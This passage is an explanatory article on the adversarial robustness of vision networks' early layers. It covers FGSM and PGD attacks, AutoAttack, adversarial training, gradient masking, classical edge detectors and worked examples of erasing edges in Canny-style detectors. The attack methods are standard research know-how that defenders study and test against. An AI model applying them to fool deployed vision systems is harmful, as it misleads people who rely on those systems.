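# Adversarial robustness of the early feature-extraction stages of vision networks

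## What early visual stages do and how they are attacked

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "golden retriever". Modern classifiers are mostly deep neural networks, which compute the label through a stack of layers, each using the output of the layers before it. The first few layers, called the early layers, respond to local patterns such as edges, colour contrasts and simple textures. Later layers receive only the output of these early layers. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters the image to make it fail. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier fail. They have not settled how much of this weakness lies in the early layers. Retraining experiments point to those layers, but direct measurements often find that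 an attack changes early features very little.

### From pixels to a label

A photograph of a golden retriever on dark grass, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. 224 × 224 is the usual input size for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The first layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 64 filters. Each filter is a 7 × 7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, 147 weights in all. The network places a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that covers it, and adds up the products. The sum measures how well that patch of the picture matches the filter's pattern. The network then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole picture. This operation is called convolution, and the resulting grid of sums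 is called a feature map. Training turns many first-layer filters into small edge detectors. In a photo of a pale dog on dark grass, one of the 64 maps will therefore have large values along the dog's back, where fur meets grass, and values near zero where the grass is evenly blurred.

The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves each time. ResNet-50 uses a stride of two here, which halves the map's height and width, to 112 × 112. Pooling shrinks the map again by replacing each small block with a single value, which in ResNet-50 is the largest in a 3 × 3 window. The window moves two places at a time, leaving a 56 × 56 map.

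A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. For a first-layer unit in ResNet-50 that region is 7 pixels wide. For later units it follows a simple rule:

new width = old width + (window size − 1) × spacing

where the spacing is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring units of the layer below. Pooling gives 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels, and the next 3 × 3 convolution gives 11 + 2 × 4 = 19. After a few more layers a unit can respond to a stretch of contour, then to an ear or a muzzle, and eventually to the entire dog. The last layer converts these responses into 1,000 scores, one per class, and the highest score decides the label.

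A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the image into square patches, commonly 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels with 768 numbers each, and multiplying every patch by the same learned matrix. This patch embedding is equivalent to a convolution with 16 × 16 filters and a stride of 16. Because the patches do not overlap, an edge that runs along a patch border is split between two of them. The blocks that follow let every patch exchange information with every other, so the receptive field covers the whole image almost immediately. Singh, Croce and Hein replaced the patch embedding with a stem of ordinary convolutions and found that their adversarially trained networks were more robust to types of perturbation not used in training.

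### The attacker's problem

Write x for the image, y for its correct label and f for the network with weights θ. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, usually minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The constraint is that no pixel value may change by more than epsilon. The usual limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the range from black to white. These limits are part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. Some threat models instead limit the total size of the perturbation, measured by the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted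 attack succeeds with any wrong label.

Small pixel changes can remove much of an early filter's response. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 across each row responds to vertical edges. On a soft edge where brightness rises by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its response is 0.3. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to epsilon = 8/255 can brighten the dark side and darken the bright side, which reduces the response by 6 × 8/255, or about 0.19. Random changes of the same size per pixel partly cancel and typically shift the response by about 0.08. For any filter, the largest possible shift is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. However, neighbouring filters share pixels, so one perturbation cannot cause the largest shift in all of them at once.

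The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, solves the attacker's problem in a single step. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards to its gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss. Then every pixel value moves by the full epsilon in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

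If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, no permitted perturbation could do better. It curves, and one large step often overshoots.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. As Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set it out, the attack starts from a random perturbation inside the bound, computes the gradient at the perturbed image, moves each pixel value by a step α in the direction of the sign, and cuts back any change that exceeds epsilon:

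δ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip(δ⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ⁽ᵗ⁾), y)))

The loop then repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 steps of 2/255 to make training images and 40 steps for many of their tests.

A researcher who tests a defence using PGD with badly chosen settings will overestimate its robustness. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, fixes the settings in advance and runs four attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between class scores, which stays informative when the network is very confident. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients. An image counts towards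 robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Accuracy under 40-step PGD tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Many experiments rely on PGD because it takes far less compute.

### Corruptions and damaged features are different tests

Common corruptions are noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage that is not optimised to fool a network. The usual test is ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of ImageNet's validation images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its large image model, trained without labels, had the best ImageNet-C result of the models compared. A good ImageNet-C result is weak evidence of robustness to attacks because, as the toy filter illustrates, an adversarial perturbation lines up with the network's gradient, unlike fog.

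Some experiments add an error η directly to the output of a hidden layer instead of changing the image. This is useful for studying how the later layers handle bad input, but an attacker who controls only the image x can produce only errors of the form η = h(x + δ) − h(x), where h is the network up to that layer and δ is a permitted change to the image. A network may therefore fail under an inserted error that no permitted image could cause. It may also withstand random errors but fail under an attack whose hidden-layer error is no larger, because the attacker chose the error's direction.

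### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and gradients, and FGSM and PGD in their plain form need both. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack, which means building or borrowing a surrogate model, computing the perturbation on it, and trying that perturbation on the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia et al., 2023) measures the success of a transfer attack by the fooling rate, the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. The survey also describes a simple way to improve transfer, which is to resize and pad the image at random during the attack. This keeps the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely, though it makes the attack slightly weaker against the surrogate.

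An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence blurs the image first, the attacker differentiates through the blur. If a component has no usable gradient, the attacker uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, then tests the resulting image on the original defence.

### Adversarial training

The most successful known defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Formally, the trainer looks for weights that keep the worst-case loss low:

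minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The trainer has to compute new perturbations each time because the weights keep changing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a 10-step attack makes a training iteration take about nine times as much compute. Many recipes use the TRADES loss, which balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

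Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images gets worse while the training loss is still falling. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), the most effective remedy so far is to add large numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

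Published robust models are, on average, less accurate on clean images than normally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured an average gap of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also score well by making its gradients useless. The adversarial images still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient does not find them. This happens when a classifier is so confident that its loss rounds to zero, or when a processing step adds fresh noise on every run.

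The standard warning signs are results that should be impossible if the attacks are working properly. Many-step PGD should not do worse than single-step FGSM. A transfer attack should not beat a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker has more information. Accuracy should fall to zero once epsilon is large enough to erase the image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack and ranks them by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. One defence on the leaderboard, built on top of an adversarially trained network, clearly shows the second sign. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the testers added attack images computed on the underlying network. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports a check that found no warning sign. Under 50-step PGD with 1,000 random restarts, its defence's accuracy levelled off above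 the AutoAttack figure.

Noise calls for a particular countermeasure. When a defence draws a new random transformation r on every run, a single gradient partly reflects the luck of that draw. The attacker therefore averages over K draws:

g = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(x + δ; rₖ), y)

and steps along the sign of g. This is expectation over transformation, and it multiplies the cost of each step by K.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, shows how far a robustness score can fall when attacks are adapted to the defence. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, attaches classifiers to intermediate layers, and combines their predictions with a ranking rule called CrossMax. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a version without adversarial training,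 which scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered the score to 54.0%, a bad sign, since AutoAttack is supposed to be the stronger test. Computing the attack on a copy that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then transferring it, gave 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the noise gave 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss brought the score down to 11.3%.

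These figures come from 100 test images, so each is uncertain by a few points, but the fall is much larger than that. The attackers also made a mistake in an earlier version of their report, where a bug allowed perturbations ten times over the limit. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate script.

### Robust accuracies in late 2026

RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness when classifying, because they are so hard to test properly. In its CIFAR-10 table, whose newest results date from 2024, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse reached 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second because an adaptive attack cut its accuracy to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97%, which is higher than the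 top entry but is not in the table.

The highest published result on ImageNet appears to be 71.0%, from Wang and colleagues. The previous best was 59.6%. Wang and colleagues used a network with a billion parameters and trained it on over a billion images from the web. Papers from 2026 mostly work at smaller scale. One of the strong robust models used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scored 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images.

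| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 95.13% | 72.03% | Huang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
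| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B | 76.30% | 56.42% | Huang and colleagues |

Most defences score well below these leaders. The RobustBench models that Bunzel surveyed had an average robust accuracy of 53.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on ImageNet. A target of 100% is not sensible, because some attacked images no longer fit their original label. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small human study that this was true of about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images AutoAttack produced against their best network, which puts human performance near 90%. They calculated that reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

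## Models of early vision, from the retina to learned filters

The edge filters in the first layer of a network such as ResNet-50 look much like the receptive fields that physiologists mapped in cats in the 1950s and 1960s. Network designers copied the brain's sequence of stages, but training produced the filters. In the decades between, researchers developed formulas for what an early visual stage computes, some to describe cells and others to find edges in photographs. Engineers still build many of these formulas into networks. Several rely on an assumption about noise, which becomes important once an attacker can choose the noise.

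### Centre and surround in the retina

The retina's output cells are the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. As Kuffler (1953) pointed out in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, their discharges therefore contain everything the brain receives from the eye. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Hartline had already borrowed the term "receptive field" from the study of touch and used it for the area of retina where light makes a given cell fire. Kuffler shone small spots of light on cat retinas and found that this area has two concentric parts. In an on-centre cell, light in the middle raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it, while in an off-centre cell these effects are reversed.

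In 1965 Rodieck turned this into a formula. The sensitivity of the centre and that of the surround each fall off as a Gaussian, or bell curve, and the cell's output is the difference between the two. At distance r from the middle of the field, the cell gives light the weight

w(r) = k_c · exp(−r²/2σ_c²) − k_s · exp(−r²/2σ_s²), with σ_s larger than σ_c

This is the difference of Gaussians. If k_c·σ_c² equals k_s·σ_s², the weights add up to zero, so even lighting produces no response and the filter keeps only local differences in brightness. A cell just on the bright side of an edge has part of its surround in the dark, so the surround inhibits it less and the response is positive. A cell just on the dark side gives a negative response.

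Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1966), in *The contrast sensitivity of retinal ganglion cells of the cat*, tested the formula with drifting gratings, which are stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. For each stripe width, they measured the contrast a cell needed to give the same small response. A difference of two Gaussians fitted the results well for all 21 X-cells they measured this way. X-cells add up light almost linearly, but Y-cells, another type of ganglion cell, do not, so the formula describes only part of what the retina sends to the brain. It is still the usual starting point for artificial retinas, including the fixed front end that Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) placed before an ordinary network in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*.

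### Simple and complex cells

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate body, a relay whose cells also have concentric receptive fields, to the primary visual cortex, or V1. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 cortical cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen.

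They classed 233 of these cells as simple. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions that lie side by side with straight boundaries between them. A common arrangement is a narrow excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on each side. The best stationary stimulus for such a cell is a bright slit that just fills the strip, and turning the slit by more than five to ten degrees usually removes most of the response. Other simple cells have only two regions and respond best to an edge that falls exactly on the boundary. In both cases, a map made with small spots is enough to predict roughly how the cell will respond to other shapes.

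The remaining 70 cells were complex. They also needed a slit, bar or edge of a particular orientation, but most tolerated shifts in its position. Small spots often had no effect on them, so Hubel and Wiesel had to find the right stimulus by trial and error. The count of simple cells may be too high, because Hubel and Wiesel had studied 117 of them mainly with moving stimuli and warned that some of these might have shown complex properties on further study.

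Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how the cortex could build these receptive fields. If several geniculate cells with on-centres along a line excite the same cortical cell, that cell has a long excitatory strip and behaves as a simple cell. If several simple cells with the same orientation but slightly different positions excite one further cell, that cell behaves as a complex cell, because an edge of the right orientation activates some of the simple cells wherever it falls. Hubel and Wiesel had no direct evidence for this wiring and asked readers not to take it literally. They speculated that higher-level cells could respond to a whole shape regardless of its position. Designers of recognition networks later adopted the same plan of matching a pattern, pooling over nearby positions, and repeating both steps.

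### The Gabor function

A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a Gaussian, and it describes a simple cell's field compactly. The physicist Dennis Gabor introduced the one-dimensional form in 1946 to analyse signals. In the 1980s John Daugman and others applied a two-dimensional form to vision:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²)/2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ, y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

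Here θ sets the orientation, λ the spacing of the stripes, σ the size of the patch, and γ how elongated it is. The phase ψ sets where the stripes fall within the patch. A phase of zero gives a bright strip with dark flanks, while 90 degrees gives an edge filter, with one bright side and one dark side.

A filter that measures position very precisely cannot also measure stripe spacing very precisely. Gabor studied this trade-off, and the complex-valued version of his function achieves the best combined precision theoretically possible.

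Gabor functions also give a simple model of complex cells, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen published in 1985. The model adds the squares of two Gabor responses whose phases differ by 90 degrees. If a grating with phase φ produces a·cos φ in one filter and a·sin φ in the other, the sum is a² for every value of φ, so the output stays the same as the stripes slide across the field.

Derivatives of Gaussians, which have a striped shape similar to that of Gabor functions, also describe simple cells well. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* compares the two and describes how physiologists now map receptive fields by showing an animal white noise. This method recovers a neuron's entire receptive field if the neuron is linear.

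### Divisive normalisation

Doubling the contrast of an image doubles the response of a linear filter. The responses of V1 cells level off instead. They also fall when the experimenter adds a second grating at right angles to the first, even if the second grating has no effect on its own. In the early 1990s David Heeger and others explained both facts by dividing each cell's response by the pooled activity of many cells:

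R_j = γ · D_jⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ D_kⁿ)

D_j is the output of cell j's linear filter, and the sum runs over all cells in the pool. The constant γ sets the maximum response, and σ sets the contrast at which the response reaches half that maximum. The exponent n is about 2 in V1, according to *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*.

For example, suppose γ = 100 spikes per second, σ = 10% contrast and n = 2, and each grating adds its own contrast to the pool. A well-oriented grating at 10% contrast gives a response of 100 × 100/(100 + 100), or 50 spikes per second. At full contrast the response is about 99, so a tenfold increase in contrast less than doubles it. If a 20% grating at right angles joins the 10% one, the numerator stays the same but the denominator rises from 200 to 600, and the response drops to about 17.

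To a first approximation, the retina encodes brightness as local contrast, (I − I_m)/I_m, where I is the light intensity at a point and I_m is the average intensity nearby. A point of brightness 60 in surroundings of 50 has a contrast of 0.2. Halving the illumination halves both values, so the contrast stays the same.

Textbooks usually assume that the normalisation pool in V1 includes all orientations equally. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* tested this by fitting a normalisation model to macaque V1 responses to natural images. In the fitted model, features were normalised mostly by other features of similar orientation. The model predicted the responses better than a linear filter followed by a fixed non-linearity, but less well than convolutional networks.

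### Zero crossings and the primal sketch

Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, started from the purpose of early vision instead of the behaviour of cells. They objected to calling a simple cell a "bar detector" because a linear cell responds more to a bright edge than to a dim bar, so its firing rate alone cannot establish that a bar is present. They argued that the early stages had to produce an explicit list of the brightness changes in the image, which later stages could use to work out surfaces and lighting.

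Their method first blurs the image with a Gaussian, which removes detail below a chosen scale. After the blur, brightness changes fastest where its first derivative peaks and its second derivative crosses zero. For instance, a row of pixels across a soft edge might have the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The second differences at the five inner pixels are 0, 0.3, 0, −0.3 and 0. The sign changes at the pixel with value 0.5, so the method places the edge there.

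In two dimensions the derivative needs a direction. Marr and Hildreth avoided computing several by using the Laplacian, ∇², which is the sum of the second derivatives along two perpendicular directions and is the same for every orientation. Blurring and taking the Laplacian combine into a single filter:

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²)

This works well if brightness varies linearly along the edge. Otherwise, the detected edge can lie slightly to one side of the real one.

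Apart from its sign, the filter is almost a difference of Gaussians. Marr and Hildreth calculated that the best approximation has a surround about 1.6 times as wide as the centre, close to the ratio of 1.75 that psychologists had estimated for some channels in human vision. They therefore suggested that geniculate cells carry the filtered image and that some simple cells find its zero crossings. When an on-centre cell and a neighbouring off-centre cell are both active, a zero crossing lies between them, so a cell that fires only when both are active would detect it. A cell that combines a row of such pairs would detect an edge of one orientation.

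Fine and coarse filters produce different zero crossings. To combine them, Marr and Hildreth treated a crossing that appears at the same place and orientation in filters of several neighbouring sizes as one physical event, such as an object's border or a change in paint. The result is the raw primal sketch, a list of edges, bars, blobs and line endings. A typical entry from one of their test images is an edge at position (104, 23) with orientation 120, contrast −25, length 25 and width 4. Grouping the listed elements into larger ones gives the full primal sketch.

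### Canny's edge detector

A zero crossing occurs however faint the change in brightness, and Marr and Hildreth applied no threshold. *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection* (Canny, 1986) made noise central to the problem. Canny added white Gaussian noise of strength n₀ to a one-dimensional edge G(x) and looked for the filter f(x) that would best find the edge. White Gaussian noise consists of random values that follow a bell curve and are unrelated from one point to the next.

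The filter had to meet three criteria. The first is good detection, which means missing few real edges and marking few false ones. Canny measured it as the filter's response to the edge divided by its typical response to the noise:

SNR = |∫ G(−x) f(x) dx| / (n₀ · √∫ f(x)² dx)

Good localisation means marking the edge close to its true position. Its measure is the inverse of the typical distance between the two:

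Localisation = |∫ G′(−x) f′(x) dx| / (n₀ · √∫ f′(x)² dx)

For a step edge, the filter that maximises the product of these two measures subtracts the average brightness on one side from the average on the other. But when the image is noisy, the filter's output has many sharp peaks around a single edge. Canny therefore added the criterion that each edge should produce only one response, and imposed it by requiring a minimum average distance between peaks caused by noise.

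Detection and localisation pull against each other. Making the filter w times as wide improves detection by a factor of √w and worsens localisation by the same factor. What can be fixed is the filter's shape, and Canny found it by numerical optimisation. The best shape is close to the derivative of a Gaussian:

f(x) = −(x/σ²) · exp(−x²/2σ²)

This approximation does about 20% worse than the optimal filter on the product of detection and localisation and about 10% worse on multiple responses. Canny used it anyway because it takes much less computation in two dimensions. The resulting algorithm has four steps:

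1. Smooth the image with a Gaussian.
2. At each pixel, compute the horizontal and vertical rates of change, g_x and g_y. The edge strength is √(g_x² + g_y²), and the two values also give the direction in which brightness changes fastest.
3. Compare each pixel with its neighbours on either side along that direction, and discard it unless it is the strongest. This is non-maximum suppression, and it thins a broad ridge of high values to a line.
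4. Apply a high threshold and a low one, in a ratio of two or three to one. Keep every pixel above the high threshold. Also keep every pixel above the low threshold that connects to one of these through a chain of pixels that are all above the low threshold.

The linking in the last step prevents streaking, where a contour breaks into dashes because its strength fluctuates around a single threshold. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, a contour with strengths 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.18 is kept whole. A single threshold of 0.2 would keep only its first pixel, and a single threshold of 0.1 would keep the whole contour but also isolated specks of noise.

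Canny's original program also estimated the noise in each image and set the thresholds to match. It used filters of several widths, and added an edge from a wide filter only when the edges found by narrower filters could not account for the wide filter's response. Most later software omits these parts and leaves the user to choose the thresholds and the amount of smoothing.

Canny argued that this detector handles noise better than the Laplacian. The Laplacian includes a second derivative along the edge, where brightness hardly changes, so that term adds noise but no information about the edge.

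For decades, programs used edge maps like these as the input to later processing. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (Cosgrove and Yuille, 2019) describes how learned features replaced explicit edge detection in tasks such as image classification, though networks still learn edge-like filters.

### Sparse coding

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that edge filters can emerge from the statistics of natural images without anyone specifying what an edge is. They treated a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

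I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y) + error

The patterns φᵢ are the same for all patches, while the coefficients aᵢ differ from patch to patch. Olshausen and Field looked for patterns that reproduce the patches accurately while keeping most coefficients at or near zero. This means minimising

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

where the outer sum in the first term runs over the pixels of the patch. S is a penalty on active coefficients, such as the absolute value |a|, and λ sets how much sparseness counts against accuracy. The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the patterns fixed, it finds the best coefficients for each patch. With the coefficients fixed, it nudges every pattern in the direction that reduces the remaining error.

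They ran this on 16 × 16 patches from photographs of natural scenes, with 192 initially random patterns. Most of the patterns turned into small striped patches of different positions, orientations and widths, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. This happens because natural images contain contours, and a few edge-shaped patterns can describe a patch with a contour, whereas it would take many individual pixels or many waves that cover the whole patch. Principal component analysis, which minimises only the squared error and has no sparseness penalty, produces mostly patterns that extend over the entire patch.

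Each coefficient in this model depends on the others, unlike the output of a filter. Once one pattern has accounted for an edge, a similar pattern has little left to account for, so its coefficient stays near zero. Divisive normalisation also makes units compete, and *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* examines how the two ideas are connected.

### From the Neocognitron to convolutional networks

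Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, published in 1980, implemented Hubel and Wiesel's proposal as a computer program. It alternates layers of S-cells, named after simple cells, with layers of C-cells, named after complex cells. Each group of S-cells detects the same pattern at every position, which amounts to convolution. A C-cell responds if any S-cell in a small neighbourhood does, so the pattern can shift slightly without changing the output. Fukushima trained the network without labels, by strengthening the input connections of whichever S-cells responded most strongly. It learned to tell numerals apart even when they were shifted or somewhat distorted.

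HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999, is a model of object recognition in the brain with the same alternation. Its main change was to pool by taking the maximum:

C = max over positions p of S(p)

A complex cell takes the maximum of its inputs, which keeps only the best match, because in a sum several weak matches from a cluttered background could produce the same output as one good match. A 2007 version by Thomas Serre and colleagues begins with Gabor filters in four orientations and 16 sizes, then takes maxima over neighbouring positions and sizes. The next layer compares the result X with stored patches P, using exp(−β‖X − P‖²), and the model then takes a final maximum over the whole image. The stored patches and the final classifier come from training images, but the Gabor filters are fixed.

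In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues removed this last fixed part in a network for reading handwritten postcodes. It kept the shared local filters but learned all its weights, including those in the first layer, by following the gradient of the error on labelled examples. The approach became dominant in 2012, when AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the next best entry. AlexNet also used a form of divisive normalisation, dividing each response by (2 + 0.0001 · Σa²)^0.75, where a ranges over the responses of a few neighbouring filters at the same position. Later networks mostly use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map with averages computed during training, so neighbouring filters no longer reduce each other's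 responses in this way.

### What trained networks contain in their first layers

The first layer of AlexNet has 96 filters, each 11 × 11 pixels. In the pictures Krizhevsky and colleagues published, most are either striped patches that resemble Gabor functions or soft blobs of colour. The network ran on two graphics processors with limited communication between them. The filters on one were mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured, and the researchers saw this division every time they trained the network.

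Jason Yosinski and colleagues observed in 2014 that Gabor-like filters and colour blobs appear in almost any deep network trained on natural images, and that researchers who do not find them usually suspect a software bug. Cosgrove and Yuille repeat the claim that such filters emerge whatever the dataset or task. The claim fairly summarises what people had seen, but the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues tested something narrower, which was how well features carry over between two similar sets of photographs. They divided ImageNet's classes into two random halves and trained a network on each. They then froze the first few layers of one network and trained new later layers on the other half. Accuracy hardly changed when they froze one or two layers but began to fall when they froze more.

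The shape of a filter also depends on the network's design. The 3 × 3 filters in the VGG networks are too small to hold several stripes that fade with distance from the center, so larger patterns can appear only when later layers combine these filters.

Chris Olah and colleagues published the most detailed inventory of early features in 2020, for InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They sorted the roughly one thousand units in its first five layers into families by hand, using each unit's weights and images that activated it strongly. In the first layer, 28 of the 64 units are Gabor filters, 27 respond to colour contrast and nine fit neither group. The second layer contains units that combine several Gabor filters of the same orientation but different phase. Their response changes little when a pattern shifts slightly, and Olah and colleagues called them complex Gabor units, after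 Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. The third layer has units for lines, tiny curves and simple textures. The fourth and fifth layers have units for longer curves, boundaries between objects, and places where a fine texture meets a smooth area. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement, and the inventory covers only one network, but it gives concrete examples of what an attack on early features could alter.

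### The noise in each model

The difference of Gaussians, Hubel and Wiesel's wiring and the Gabor function describe cells without including noise. Heeger's normalisation formula does not include noise either, but *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* derives a similar computation from noise in the sensors. To estimate the features of a stimulus as well as possible from noisy sensors, neurons should inhibit one another divisively. For simple stimuli, their responses then follow Heeger's formula.

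Marr and Hildreth had no formula for noise and relied on agreement between scales to identify edges. This is reasonable against random noise, because accidental zero crossings rarely line up across filters of different sizes. But an attacker can create zero crossings that do line up by adding a faint step to a smooth area, since a step produces a zero crossing at the same place at every scale.

The squared error in sparse coding implicitly assumes independent Gaussian noise at every pixel. Little of that noise resembles any particular pattern φᵢ, so most of it ends up in the error term. A perturbation shaped like φᵢ instead changes the coefficient aᵢ. Ordinary network training makes no explicit assumption about noise. It lowers the average loss on photographs, which include noise from cameras and compression, and gives no guarantee for perturbations that do not occur in photographs.

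Canny's analysis makes it possible to calculate how much the choice of noise matters. With the derivative-of-Gaussian filter above, a step edge of height A gives a response of A. White noise of strength n₀ gives a typical response of about 0.94 · n₀/√σ, so widening the filter from σ = 1 to σ = 4 halves the effect of the noise. As with any filter, the most an attacker can shift the response is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is

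ε · ∫ |f(x)| dx = 2ε

which does not depend on σ. More smoothing therefore gives no protection. At epsilon = 8/255, an attacker can erase any step smaller than about 6% of the range from black to white. A somewhat stronger edge survives the change in brightness but can still drop below the detector's thresholds, so small changes that someone has chosen can defeat a detector that copes well with much larger random noise.

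## Attacks on classical edge and keypoint detectors

Hand-designed feature extractors such as Canny's edge detector have few stages and no learned weights, so an attacker can sometimes calculate by hand which pixels to change. A filter's output varies smoothly with the image, but a detector that applies a threshold to this output either keeps an edge or discards it. Discarding one edge pixel can cause the loss of many others.

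### Thresholds and linking in an edge detector

Suppose a row of four pixels has values 100, 100, 110 and 110 on the 0 to 255 scale. A central difference estimates the gradient at a pixel as half the difference between its two neighbours, which gives (110 − 100)/2 = 5 at both middle pixels. If an attacker raises the two dark pixels and lowers the two bright ones by one level each, the row becomes 101, 101, 109, 109 and the gradient falls to 4. A detector with a threshold of 4.5 would find the edge in the original row but miss it in the altered one.

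Edge linking makes the damage larger, because Canny's detector keeps weak edge pixels only where they connect to a strong one. Suppose the high threshold is 7 and the low one is 3, and a vertical contour of 20 pixels has a strength of 7.5 at one pixel and between 4 and 6 at the other 19. The detector keeps all 20. If the attacker changes the pixels just left and right of the strong one by one intensity level each, its strength drops to 6.5. The contour no longer has a strong pixel, so all 20 disappear, even though the gradient at the other 19 is unchanged. With Canny's initial smoothing, the attacker would have to change a few more pixels. An attacker can also create a chain of false edges by raising the edge strength of one pixel in a faint texture above 7.

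Programs that detect straight lines often apply another threshold to the edge map. In the Hough transform, a standard method, each edge pixel adds one vote to every line that could pass through it, and the program reports lines with enough votes. If a line needs 50 votes and the side of a lane marking supplies 60, losing 20 edge pixels leaves 40, so the program no longer reports the line.

### How SIFT selects keypoints

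Most published attacks on hand-designed extractors target SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT finds distinctive points in an image, called keypoints, and describes the area around each with a list of 128 numbers, called a descriptor. Programs compare descriptors from two photographs to recognise the same object or scene in both.

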